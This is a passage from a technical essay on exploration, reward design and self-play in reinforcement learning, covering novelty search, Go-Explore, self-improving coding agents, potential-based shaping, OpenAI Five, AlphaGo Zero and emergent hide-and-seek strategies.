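The tabular assumption matters too. A neural network shares its weights between situations, so raising the probability of one action shifts others. In a very small example from *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025), four actions give rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, the learner knows these rewards exactly, and each action's score is a weighted sum of two features. With one assignment of features, training reaches 9 from any starting point. If the second and third actions swap features, training can stop at 8, because every gradual shift from there to 9 passes through mixtures that include the worse actions. Some weighting of the features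 ranks the actions in order of reward under the first assignment, but none does under the second. Lin and colleagues consider such a weighting a key requirement for guaranteed success, but it is not enough on its own. In another of their examples, a weighting reproduces the rewards exactly, yet training from some starting points still misses the best action. The failures come entirely from how the policy represents its choices, since nothing in these examples is hidden, delayed or random.

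Practical training usually violates all of these assumptions. A game-playing program, for example, starts each game from the opening position, plays a limited number of games, and uses a network that shares weights across positions. In the corridor, the exact gradient includes the one-in-a-million success at its proper weight, but ten thousand sampled attempts by the random policy have only a 1% chance of including a success.

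Some methods can handle both the corridor and the chain. Agarwal and colleagues note that algorithms designed for exploration, such as R-MAX, solve their chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially. R-MAX treats any action it has not tried enough as if it gave the maximum reward, so it would also go down the corridor. The reward is the same for R-MAX as for the methods that fail, so their failure is a search limit. However, R-MAX keeps records for every state and action, which is impossible in a game the size of Go.

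### Searching for novelty instead

Another response is to stop rewarding progress toward the objective. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested this idea with evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of candidates and copy the high scorers with random changes. These algorithms do not calculate a gradient, but selection can lead them into a local optimum much as following a gradient can. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable algorithm that follows the objective will not solve it in a reasonable time. This definition includes problems where the score gives no guidance, as well as those where it falls on the way to a solution.

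Their method, novelty search, scores a candidate by how much its behaviour differs from behaviour the search has already seen:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

The $\mu_i$ are the $k$ most similar behaviours among the current population and an archive of past candidates that were highly novel when they appeared. A candidate far from its nearest neighbours gets a high novelty score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the candidate joins the archive, which makes the search less likely to revisit earlier behaviours.

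In the first experiments, a small neural network controlled a simulated robot in a maze, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the exit. Objective search rewarded robots for ending close to the exit. Novelty search rewarded them for ending where few others had ended, regardless of where the exit was. In a moderately difficult maze, both methods succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and objective search 56,334. In a harder maze, dead ends ran close to the exit and the real route first led away from it. Novelty search solved that maze in 39 of 40 runs, objective search in 3, and random selection of parents in 4, so rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better there than selecting at random.

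However, the goal is to reach the exit, and the distance score only estimates progress toward it. A robot that stops in a dead end near the exit scores well but has not reached the goal. The maze therefore shows that a plausible measure of progress can mislead the search, which is a weaker conclusion than saying the goal itself misleads it.

The second experiment avoids this problem because the score and the goal were nearly the same. A two-legged robot had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as it could. Objective search rewarded distance, while novelty search rewarded paths that differed, second by second, from those of earlier robots. Over 50 runs, the walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average and those from objective search 2.88. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from objective search 6.8. Early in the search, robots get furthest by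 falling forward, and a first attempt at the rhythmic leg movement needed for walking may only make them fall sooner. More than 40% of the objective runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait.

### The argument against objectives

Lehman and Stanley draw a general conclusion from these experiments. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

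1. An objective function scores candidates by how close they come to a goal.
2. The candidates from which a solution could develop, which they call stepping stones, often score badly by that measure.
3. Selecting for higher scores discards those candidates.
4. For an ambitious goal nobody knows the stepping stones in advance, so nobody can write an objective that rewards them.
5. Methods that keep the objective but encourage diversity still take their direction from it, and can fail if local optima are common enough.
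6. So pursuing an objective can prevent a search from achieving it, and rewarding novelty may work better.

They illustrate a stepping stone that scores badly with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls, so the fingers have to move further in before they can come out. They also cite biologists who think that strong selection in nature can hold back innovation by removing intermediate forms. They argue that adding diversity is not enough, because their evolutionary algorithm already protected unusual networks from competition and still failed in the hard maze when it optimized the objective.

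They also argue that searching for novelty should work better than wandering at random because the world limits what a body can do. Many different networks make a robot fall over in the same way, and novelty search treats them as one behaviour. Once the search has found the few ways of falling, the only way to do something new is to stay upright for longer. Their algorithm also starts with small networks and gradually enlarges them, so it tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones.

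The argument's weak point is that it depends on how often stepping stones score badly, which varies by task and has to be measured. In the easier maze, the objective also sometimes misled the search, but objective-based search still succeeded every time. Lehman and Stanley themselves say it would be a mistake to conclude that novelty search is simply better, and they recommend using an objective to refine what it finds.

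### Objections and replies

Critics can object that novelty search still needs guidance, because someone has to decide which differences in behaviour count. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley compared the robots' final positions, and position is what matters for reaching an exit. When they instead described each robot by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. That measure treats robots in different parts of the maze as identical if they are equally far from the exit, so a robot that reaches a useful intermediate point can fail to count as novel because earlier robots reached a dead end at the same distance.

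In reply, they showed that the measure need not be precise. They laid a grid over the maze and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as alike. The method remained efficient for all but the two coarsest grids, and even a grid of sixteen squares made it only about three times slower. These results answer the worry about fine-tuning, but the designer still has to know to measure location.

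Novelty search can also struggle when irrelevant new behaviours are unlimited and easy to produce. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, robots could find endless new places to stop in the empty area outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs. Objective search solved it in 2, which is not significantly different, so the result doesn't favour using the objective. A large number of measurements is less of a problem. In the enclosed maze, novelty search did about as well as before with 200 positions recorded per robot, giving 400 numbers to compare. To limit irrelevant behaviour, Lehman and Stanley suggest requiring candidates to meet some minimum standard before their novelty counts, which would bring back part of an objective.

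*Objectives Are All You Need* (Boldi, Ding and Spector, 2023) more directly challenges the premise that methods which keep the objective will stay trapped in local optima. Its method splits one objective into many and chooses parents by lexicase selection. For each parent, this procedure puts the partial objectives in random order, keeps only the candidates that do best on the first, then the best of those on the second, and so on. A candidate with a poor total score can therefore become a parent if it excels at a partial objective that comes early in the order.

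Boldi and colleagues tested lexicase selection on the knight's tour, a puzzle in which a chess knight must visit each of the board's 64 squares exactly once. A tour that misses one square scores 63, but a complete tour may be completely different. They divided the board into regions and counted the visited squares in each. With 16 or 64 regions, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best solution found for each type of behaviour. Lexicase selection also found the best solution faster in a deceptive maze. The results are averages over ten runs.

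This is good evidence that a search can escape deception using only pieces of the original score. It doesn't show that lexicase selection beats novelty search, because Boldi and colleagues compared it with MAP-Elites, which also uses the objective. Dividing the reward by region also builds in the information that location matters, much as the choice of final position did for novelty search. Both methods seem to succeed partly because of that information.

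### Going back to earlier discoveries

Several later systems combined the archive from novelty search with a conventional score. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced one of them, Go-Explore, in 2019 for video games with very sparse rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull to fetch a key before scoring any points, and DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing system scored zero. Go-Explore stored the situations it had reached, grouping those that looked the same in a shrunken image of the screen. It repeatedly returned to a stored situation and explored from there. When it found a higher-scoring or shorter route to a stored situation, it replaced the old route. A later stage trained a network to reproduce the best routes reliably. Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points on the game, almost four times the previous record.

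In the corridor, if the agent can return to the furthest position it has reached, each try at the next step succeeds half the time, so it needs about 40 tries to reach the end instead of a million, with the same reward. But the agent needs a way to return. The first version of Go-Explore returned by restoring saved states of the game.

POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues presented in the same year, also changed the environment. It generated obstacle courses for two-legged walkers, trained a walker on each course, and regularly tested whether a walker from one course did better on another. Wang and colleagues then applied the same optimiser directly to courses that POET had created and solved. It failed on many of them, as did a curriculum that made an easy course steadily more like the target. Walkers trained directly on a course often learned to stop in front of an obstacle because falling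 carried a large penalty, which resembles leaving the corridor early. The comparison used only courses that POET had solved, so it does not show that POET could solve any hard course someone might choose.

Researchers have since used archives to improve coding agents, programs that use a language model to edit code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began with a simple agent that modified its own code. The system tested each working variant on coding tasks and added it to an archive. It then picked an agent from the archive to produce the next variant, favouring those with high scores and few descendants but giving every agent some chance. The language model never changed. The table gives the results after 80 rounds on SWE-bench and Polyglot, two sets of programming tasks.

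| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The large difference between the full system and the one without an archive overstates the case against following the score. Without the archive, the system continued from its latest working version even if that version was worse than its parent. A search that followed the objective would go back to the best agent, and a version that did this made most of the full system's gains. A fair estimate of what low-scoring ancestors contributed is therefore about ten percentage points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot, where eight points is four of the 50 tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3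 points, so the difference is probably real, though the evidence is thin.

The best SWE-bench agent shows that low-scoring ancestors can matter. Two of its ancestors scored below their parents, and a search that always continued from the highest-scoring agent so far might have abandoned both.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, extended the system to other tasks and let it rewrite the procedure by which it improves itself. Over five runs of each version, the median score with the archive was 0.710 for predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and 0.372 for designing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot. Without the archive, the medians were 0.0 and 0.116, although the results varied widely between runs. The version without the archive also continued from its latest agent regardless of quality, so it has the same weakness as a comparison. The initial agent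 scored zero on the paper task because it answered in the wrong format, so part of the improvement was learning how to submit an answer.

The robot task is also a small example of a deceptive objective. The goal was to raise the robot's body as high as possible. Standing tall is an obvious solution, but jumping gets higher. The full system almost always designed rewards that taught the robot to jump. Training directly on body height scored 0.348, slightly below the 0.372 from the system's rewards. The archive can't be the only reason for this result, because an earlier version with an archive and hand-written instructions for improvement often got stuck at standing tall.

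### Which methods give up the objective

Only novelty search chooses what to build on without using the objective, and even it needs the objective at the end to identify a solution. Someone has to check whether a robot has reached the exit, or which walker went furthest, because the search does not stop on its own at that point. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that it would go on to find robots that stop at slightly different points in the maze.

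In POET, each walker still trains for a high score on its own course, but the system as a whole has no final course to master. Some researchers see open-ended processes like this as a route to general intelligence. The lack of a target is a disadvantage for someone with a particular problem to solve, since POET may never generate that problem.

The other methods keep the objective throughout. Lexicase selection uses the parts of a score separately, Go-Explore uses the game's points to choose between routes, and the Darwin Gödel Machine gives high-scoring agents more chances to reproduce. Unlike simple hill climbing, these methods don't permanently rule out a candidate because its score is low now. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that takes this further. Its designers found that an agent's own test score was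 a poor guide to how much it could improve, so they rated each agent by the scores of its descendants. A stepping stone can then receive credit under the objective, but only after the search has tried building on it and scored the results.

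## The difference between the stated goal and the reward used in training

In the corridor, the reward correctly ranked reaching the far end above everything else, but it gave an untrained agent almost no help in getting there. A reward has to define the task by ranking finished behaviour and also guide the learner by ranking its poor early attempts. Designers often judge the finished system by the stated goal, such as winning, but train it on a different reward that includes hints.

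The standard reinforcement learning textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, advises that a reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues point out that the textbook breaks this rule by adding an exploration bonus for one of its agents. In their survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

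### How much a result can teach

A win-or-lose reward is the clearest way to state the goal of a game, but it carries little information. If the learner wins with probability $p$, the result of one game provides on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is largest at one bit, when wins and losses are equally likely. A learner that wins 1% of its games gets about 0.08 bits per game, because nearly every result is a loss it could have predicted. Singling out one policy from a million candidates takes about 20 bits, so at that rate it would take at least 250 games if results were the only source of information.

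Final results are rarely a learner's only source of information. Every move also shows the learner what happens next, so it can learn to predict the game, including which situations usually come before a win. These predictions provide feedback long before the game ends. Search doesn't need results from play. A chess program that knows the rules can look several moves ahead and find a forced checkmate it has never played. The one-bit bound on the information in a final result therefore matters most for a learner that adjusts its policy only from final results, and it does not cap what a system can learn from a game.

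### Bonuses that cancel out

The obvious remedy for a sparse reward is to add a bonus for progress, which researchers call reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that cannot change which policy is best. The designer gives each state $s$ a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is roughly a guess at how promising the state is. Each move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

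$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an attempt of $T$ steps, with the usual discounting, the potentials of all the states in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. Every policy's return from that starting state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that for any other form of bonus based on states and actions, there is some environment and some original reward in which adding it changes the best policy. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) showed in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that the bonuses also leave the Nash equilibria of games with several players unchanged. These are the combinations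 of policies from which no player can gain by changing alone.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the theorem, gives a small example of how another bonus can go wrong. A cyclist rides along a road with four positions. Each move between positions costs 1, and the move from the last position to the goal earns 100, so riding straight from the first position to the goal earns 97. If the designer adds 3 for every forward move between positions but leaves backward moves alone, a forward move earns 2 and a backward move costs 1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, the cyclist does better by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. A potential that rises by 3 at each position would also subtract 3 for moving back, so the round trip would cost 2, as it did originally. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which much the same mistake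 led an agent on a simulated bicycle to ride in circles.

Discounting can hide this kind of mistake. With γ = 0.99, going back and forth from the first position has a discounted return of about 51, compared with about 103 for riding to the goal, so the careless bonus does no harm. With γ = 0.999, the returns are about 500 and 106, so going back and forth becomes better than riding to the goal.

The guarantee also limits how much shaping can help. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by that state's potential, so the advantages in a policy-gradient update do not change. Suppose the potential of each position in the corridor equals the best return available from there, which is the most helpful choice possible. Under the random policy, leaving at the start is then worth −0.70 and stepping forward −0.72. Leaving is still better by 0.02, so an exact policy gradient still makes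 the agent leave.

Shaping does help learners that estimate an action's value from their estimate for the next state, instead of waiting for the end of the attempt. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that for several such methods the bonuses produce the same updates as starting the estimates at the potential. With the same potential as before, both actions at the start of the corridor begin with an estimate of 0.8. Trying to leave lowers that action's estimate towards 0.1, while stepping forward keeps its estimate at 0.8, so the agent keeps going. But the designer must already know roughly how promising each position is.

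### Rewards for limited learners

Shaping of this kind tries to leave the best policy unchanged. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, took a different approach and treated the choice of reward as a search problem of its own. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward for an agent $A$ as

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h)\right]$$

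$h$ is the history that results when $A$ learns from the reward $r$, $F$ scores that history by the stated goal, and the average covers all the environments the designer cares about. A reward that directly expresses the stated goal is always among the candidates, so the best candidate does at least as well as that reward. The best candidate can do better when the agent has limited memory, planning or learning ability.

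Sorg, Singh and Lewis demonstrated this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) with a simulated bird looking for worms. Its world had three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. After the bird ate it, a new worm appeared in one of the other two. The bird could see a worm only when standing on it, and could not remember which corridors it had checked. The designers' goal was to maximize the number of worms eaten per step.

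| Agent | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| Trained on eating alone | 0.0000086 |
| Moving at random | 0.0060 |
| Trained on the best reward found | 0.0745 |
| With memory of the places checked | 0.1153 |

When the simulated bird was trained on the designers' own goal, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, far fewer than a bird moving at random. This was probably because it kept returning to a corridor where it had once eaten, and no new worm could appear there until it had eaten somewhere else. The best reward also gave the bird credit for actions it had not recently taken in its current position, with almost seven times as much weight on these actions as on eating. This reward states the goal poorly, but it made the bird tour the corridors, which partly made up for its lack of memory.

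In another version, the bird could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Rewarding it for actions it had not taken recently helped at intermediate planning depths, in some cases as much as planning two steps further would have. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, rewarding only eating worked best. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the goal.

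A reward that differs from the stated goal can prepare an agent for a goal it cannot yet pursue. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards for an agent that could find food only in closed boxes. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward made opening boxes worthwhile even when they were empty, so the agent already knew how to reach and open them when food appeared.

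In both studies, the designers still use the stated goal to choose the training reward. This requires an extra search, because they have to train an agent on each candidate reward to learn how well it works.

### Two systems with hand-made rewards

OpenAI Five was trained with a reward that differed from its goal of winning at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. It beat the world champions in April 2019. Each player it controlled acted about 20,000 times in a typical game, so a reward for the result alone would have given little indication of which actions mattered.

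*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the goal as maximising the chance of beating professionals. The training reward gave 5 points for winning, but also 6 for destroying one of the enemy's barracks and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and it subtracted 1 when a player's character died. Every reward and penalty except the reward for winning shrank by 40% for every ten minutes of play, because fights and resources grow much larger late in a game. The team wrote the reward at the start of the project from its knowledge of the game and later made only minor changes. They modelled it loosely on potential-based shaping but note that its guarantees do not apply. One reason is that a player keeps the points for gaining gold even after losing the gold, whereas a potential would take them back.

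Berner and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that rewarded only winning and losing. To their surprise, the system learned to beat a hand-written bot consistently. It reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the bot scores about 100. The version that beat the champions scored 254. A gap of ten points corresponds to winning about 85% of games. The system learned far more slowly than with the full reward and played less effectively early in the game, though it had learned to coordinate fights late in the game. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) quotes OpenAI's description of win-only training as "an order of magnitude slower".

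The experiment shows that rewarding only wins was enough for the system to learn competent play, and that hints made learning faster. The gap between 155 and 254 does not measure the effect of the hints, because the champion version trained for ten months on far more computing power. It is unknown how good a Dota 2 system rewarded only for wins would have become with the same training. A later program for the strategy game Generals.io did train on wins alone.

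Shaping rewards can also restrict which strategies a system finds. Shi and Knox (2026) argue in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that these rewards tend to carry over people's ideas of how to do a task. OpenAI Five's shaping rewards were for things that human players generally agree are good, so a winning strategy that sacrificed those things would have started at a disadvantage. This bias comes from the attempt to make winning easier to learn, not from the clear goal of winning.

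The designers of Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony AI's program for a car-racing game, had to revise the reward used in training. According to the Sony paper that Mathewson quotes, the agent earned rewards for speed along the track and penalties for leaving the course, hitting a wall or losing traction. This gave it useful feedback almost immediately. But when an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and collect the reward for progress without risking a crash. Adding a reward for passing helped it learn to overtake.

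A hypothetical 50-kilometre race shows why. A car that finishes five metres behind the winner has made 99.99% as much progress, so overtaking would add almost nothing to its reward and would risk a collision. The problem was therefore that the reward measured progress rather than winning. A clear reward for winning would have ranked the two cars correctly, though it would have been harder to learn from. A reward for passing also needs care, because unless the penalty for being overtaken matches the reward for overtaking, a car can gain reward by dropping back and passing again, like the cyclist on the road.

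### Fitting a reward to one algorithm

If a good training reward makes up for a learner's weaknesses, it may not suit a learner with different ones. Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The goal was to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible, but the agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Each reward assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

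Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on 107 such rewards. For most pairs of algorithms, a reward's rank with one was nearly unrelated to its rank with the other. In the most extreme case, the same reward produced 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 attempts with DDQN and only 107 with A2C. They picked that case because the difference was so large, and the difference shrank but did not disappear when they ran each algorithm 30 more times. Their 90% bounds on the average were 94,790 to 182,944 steps for DDQN and at most 59,114 for A2C. For A2C and a third algorithm, PPO, the best of the 107 rewards was the stated goal itself.

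The team then gave 30 people with expertise in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Almost all of them added hints to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the goal alone. Booth and colleagues checked for overfitting among the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. For 15 of them, a reward they had tried and dropped did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Fitting a reward to one algorithm can be reasonable, since the optimal reward problem asks for a reward that suits a particular learner. But comparisons between algorithms are unreliable if the designers tuned the reward for one of them.

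More seriously, 53% of the experts submitted a reward that defined the wrong task in at least some layouts. One expert's reward was −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward was to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, collecting 0.3 at nearly every step. The expert had ranked the four conditions by how good each seemed, as 83% of the participants did at some point, without working out what the rewards would add up to over time. The study covers only one toy problem, but such mistakes should have been easier to avoid in a problem this simple.

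### Rewards written by language models

Recent systems use a language model for this trial and error. The model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several rewards as short programs. The system trains a policy on each reward, measures how well the policy performs the task, and returns the results to the model for another round. EUREKA, which established this fully automatic procedure, rewrites the whole reward each time. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a collection of reward components. It reuses the ones that worked, adjusts their weights, and returns to the previous collection if a round of changes makes performance clearly worse.

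MLREF was compared with two other systems, EUREKA and RF-Agent, on 17 simulated robot tasks. Scores on the seven locomotion tasks were scaled so that 0 matches training on a sparse reward and 1 matches training on a human-written reward. MLREF averaged 3.29, RF-Agent 2.63 and EUREKA 2.14, so all three beat the human-written rewards on average. But MLREF did not lead consistently across tasks. It had the best result on four of the seven locomotion tasks and only two of the ten manipulation tasks, where it averaged 0.708 against 0.664 for EUREKA.

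Stacking blocks remained hard. MLREF scored 0.313, the best of the three, with a standard deviation of 0.244 across training runs. Liu and colleagues call its performance on such sparse-reward tasks modest and suggest more exploration early in the search. Writing the hints automatically does not remove the difficulty of a sparse reward, because the system still compares candidate rewards by whether the trained robot succeeds.

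## Self-play and the discovery of strategies no one taught

Self-play avoids much of the difficulty of a sparse reward, because even a beginner wins about half its games against a copy of itself. The copy also becomes harder to beat as the learner improves, so earning the same reward takes more and more skill.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes self-play in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, as a sequence of objectives. Each objective is to beat a particular opponent, so a new opponent creates a new objective. Self-play takes the current player as the opponent, finds a player that beats it, and repeats the process with that player as the next opponent.

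The Elo scale, which chess and Go players use for ratings, shows why the opponent should improve too. If $f(v)$ is the rating of player $v$, then

$$P(v \text{ beats } w) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(f(v)-f(w))/400}}$$

A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent has about a 76% chance of winning, and one rated 800 points above has a 99% chance. A small gain in rating changes this chance most when the players are equal, and only about a twenty-fifth as much when the lead is 800 points. A learner that kept playing a fixed beginner would therefore soon get almost no useful signal from its results.

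### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it the rules, the grid layout of the board and the board's symmetries, and started its network with random weights. Training then repeated five steps:

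1. **Network.** The network takes a position and produces a probability $p$ for every move, along with an estimate $v$ of the final result, from −1 to +1.
2. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates.
3. **Move.** The program favours the moves that the search visited most often.
4. **Result.** When the game ends, every position in it gets a label $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
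5. **Update.** The weights change so that $p$ moves closer to the search's visit shares π, and $v$ moves closer to $z$.

The update reduces the following error, apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large:

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

The improved network then guided the search in later games. A new version had to win more than 55% of 400 test games before it took over generating training games.

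In step 2, each simulation chooses the move with the highest total of two numbers. One is the average value found for that move so far. The other is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

$$U(a) = c\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N_a}$$

Here $N$ is the number of simulations so far, $N_a$ is the number that tried move $a$, and $c$ is a constant. The bonus for an untried move grows until the search tries it.

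This makes a large difference for a good move that the network rarely plays. In the earlier example, a policy played moves A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, and the moves were worth 0, 0.2 and 0.9. A plain policy gradient pushed C up less than a fifth as hard as it pushed B. Suppose a search with $c = 1$ starts from the same probabilities and evaluates the moves correctly. It first tries C after about 485 simulations, then spends nearly all the remaining simulations on it. C ends with about 70% of the visits, so the update from this single search pulls its probability from 1% towards 70%.

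Search also gives the network much more information than the game's result does. A game of 150 moves has one result, which carries at most one bit, but the search provides a target at each of the 150 positions. Picking one move from 250 takes about eight bits, so the targets could carry more than a thousand bits per game. The real figure is much lower, because the network's choice often matches the search's already. The targets are also specific to each position, unlike the result.

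However, the search depends on the network's estimates of the positions it reaches. If those estimates are wrong for a whole class of positions, the search can repeat the error.

### Predicting human moves and playing well

To compare self-play with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict moves in human games. It correctly predicted 54.3% of moves in a separate set of professional games. AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0% after three days of self-play, and a larger version predicted 51.3% after 40 days. But the self-taught player became stronger at Go than the one trained on human games within its first 24 hours of training.

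A network trained to copy people also copies their mistakes, while one rewarded only for winning gets no credit for playing like them. The two aims still overlap a lot, since AlphaGo Zero chose the same move as the professional player about half the time without having seen a human game.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. The table gives Elo ratings from a later tournament that included the larger version of AlphaGo Zero.

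| Program | Learned from human games | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

The most informative comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. Master also used hand-made descriptions of the board, so the match does not isolate the effect of human data, but it shows that a program could reach this level without either.

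AlphaGo Zero was rewarded only for winning, yet it rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including several joseki, which are standard sequences of play in a corner. It later came to prefer previously unknown variations. Ladders, a kind of capture that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

### Learning Go without search

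AlphaGo Zero's results leave open whether learning Go from scratch requires search during training. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a program trained without search. Its network estimates the value of every legal move. After a move, the estimate for that move shifts towards any immediate reward minus the next position's value to the opponent. Information about the result therefore spreads backwards from the end of the game, one move at a time.

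This kind of learning is hard to start because at first the network learns from its own random estimates. In three attempts, its outputs became identical. Liu and Wang then made three more attempts, training the network on final results for an initial period, and all three succeeded.

After five months on seven graphics processors, QZero reached 5 dan rank on an online Go platform, which Liu and Wang equate to an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100. They rate AlphaGo's network without search at about 2,200, so their claim that QZero is comparable to AlphaGo holds only for that version. QZero is also about a thousand points below AlphaGo Zero's network without search. These ratings don't establish which method is more efficient, because AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised processors just to generate games and QZero was still improving when training stopped. They do show that strong amateur play doesn't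 require search during training.

QZero's reward was not purely for winning. For a winning margin of $m$ points, it was

$$5 + 2\log_{10}(1 + m)$$

and a loss gave the same amount with a minus sign. Liu and Wang added the margin because Go programs tend to stop competing for points once the result seems certain. A win by half a point is worth 5.35, and a win by 50.5 points is worth 8.42. Under this reward, a 78% chance of the large win, with a half-point loss otherwise, is slightly better than a certain half-point win. A player who cared only about winning would take the certain win.

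### Hide-and-seek

In Go, a new strategy is a new way of placing stones. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, wanted to see whether competition could also teach agents to use objects. They agree in part that a specified objective limits what an agent training alone can learn. They consider its skills bounded by the task description, because it has little left to learn once it has solved the task. But they expected competing agents to keep setting each other new tasks.

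The agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders received +1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody received a reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The only other reward was a penalty for leaving the play area. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but received no reward for doing so.

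Six stages followed:

1. The seekers learned to chase, and the hiders to run away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters by moving boxes together and locking them.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to get over the walls.
4. Ten million games later, the hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building.
5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto it and "surfed" it to the shelter.
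6. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built.

Each strategy gave the other team a reason to find a counter. Hiders had no reason to lock ramps until seekers used them, and seekers didn't need to surf on boxes until hiders locked the ramps. Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end at stage 4. Surfing worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along while standing on the box it was holding.

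The experiment is good evidence that a reward with a short definition can lead to a long series of strategies. The environment still mattered a great deal, because fewer stages appeared when Baker and colleagues varied the layout less. The skills learned in hide-and-seek also transferred only modestly, with trained agents doing somewhat better than untrained ones on several tests of abilities such as navigation and construction.

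### When beating the last opponent is not progress

Self-play relies on the assumption that a player who beats the latest opponent has become better in general. Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can fail. If the current player always plays rock, the best response is always to play paper. The best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock. Each new player beats the one before it, but after three rounds the learner is playing rock again.

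A game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Balduzzi and colleagues show that any game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, every player's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others. Self-play makes steady progress when the transitive part dominates.

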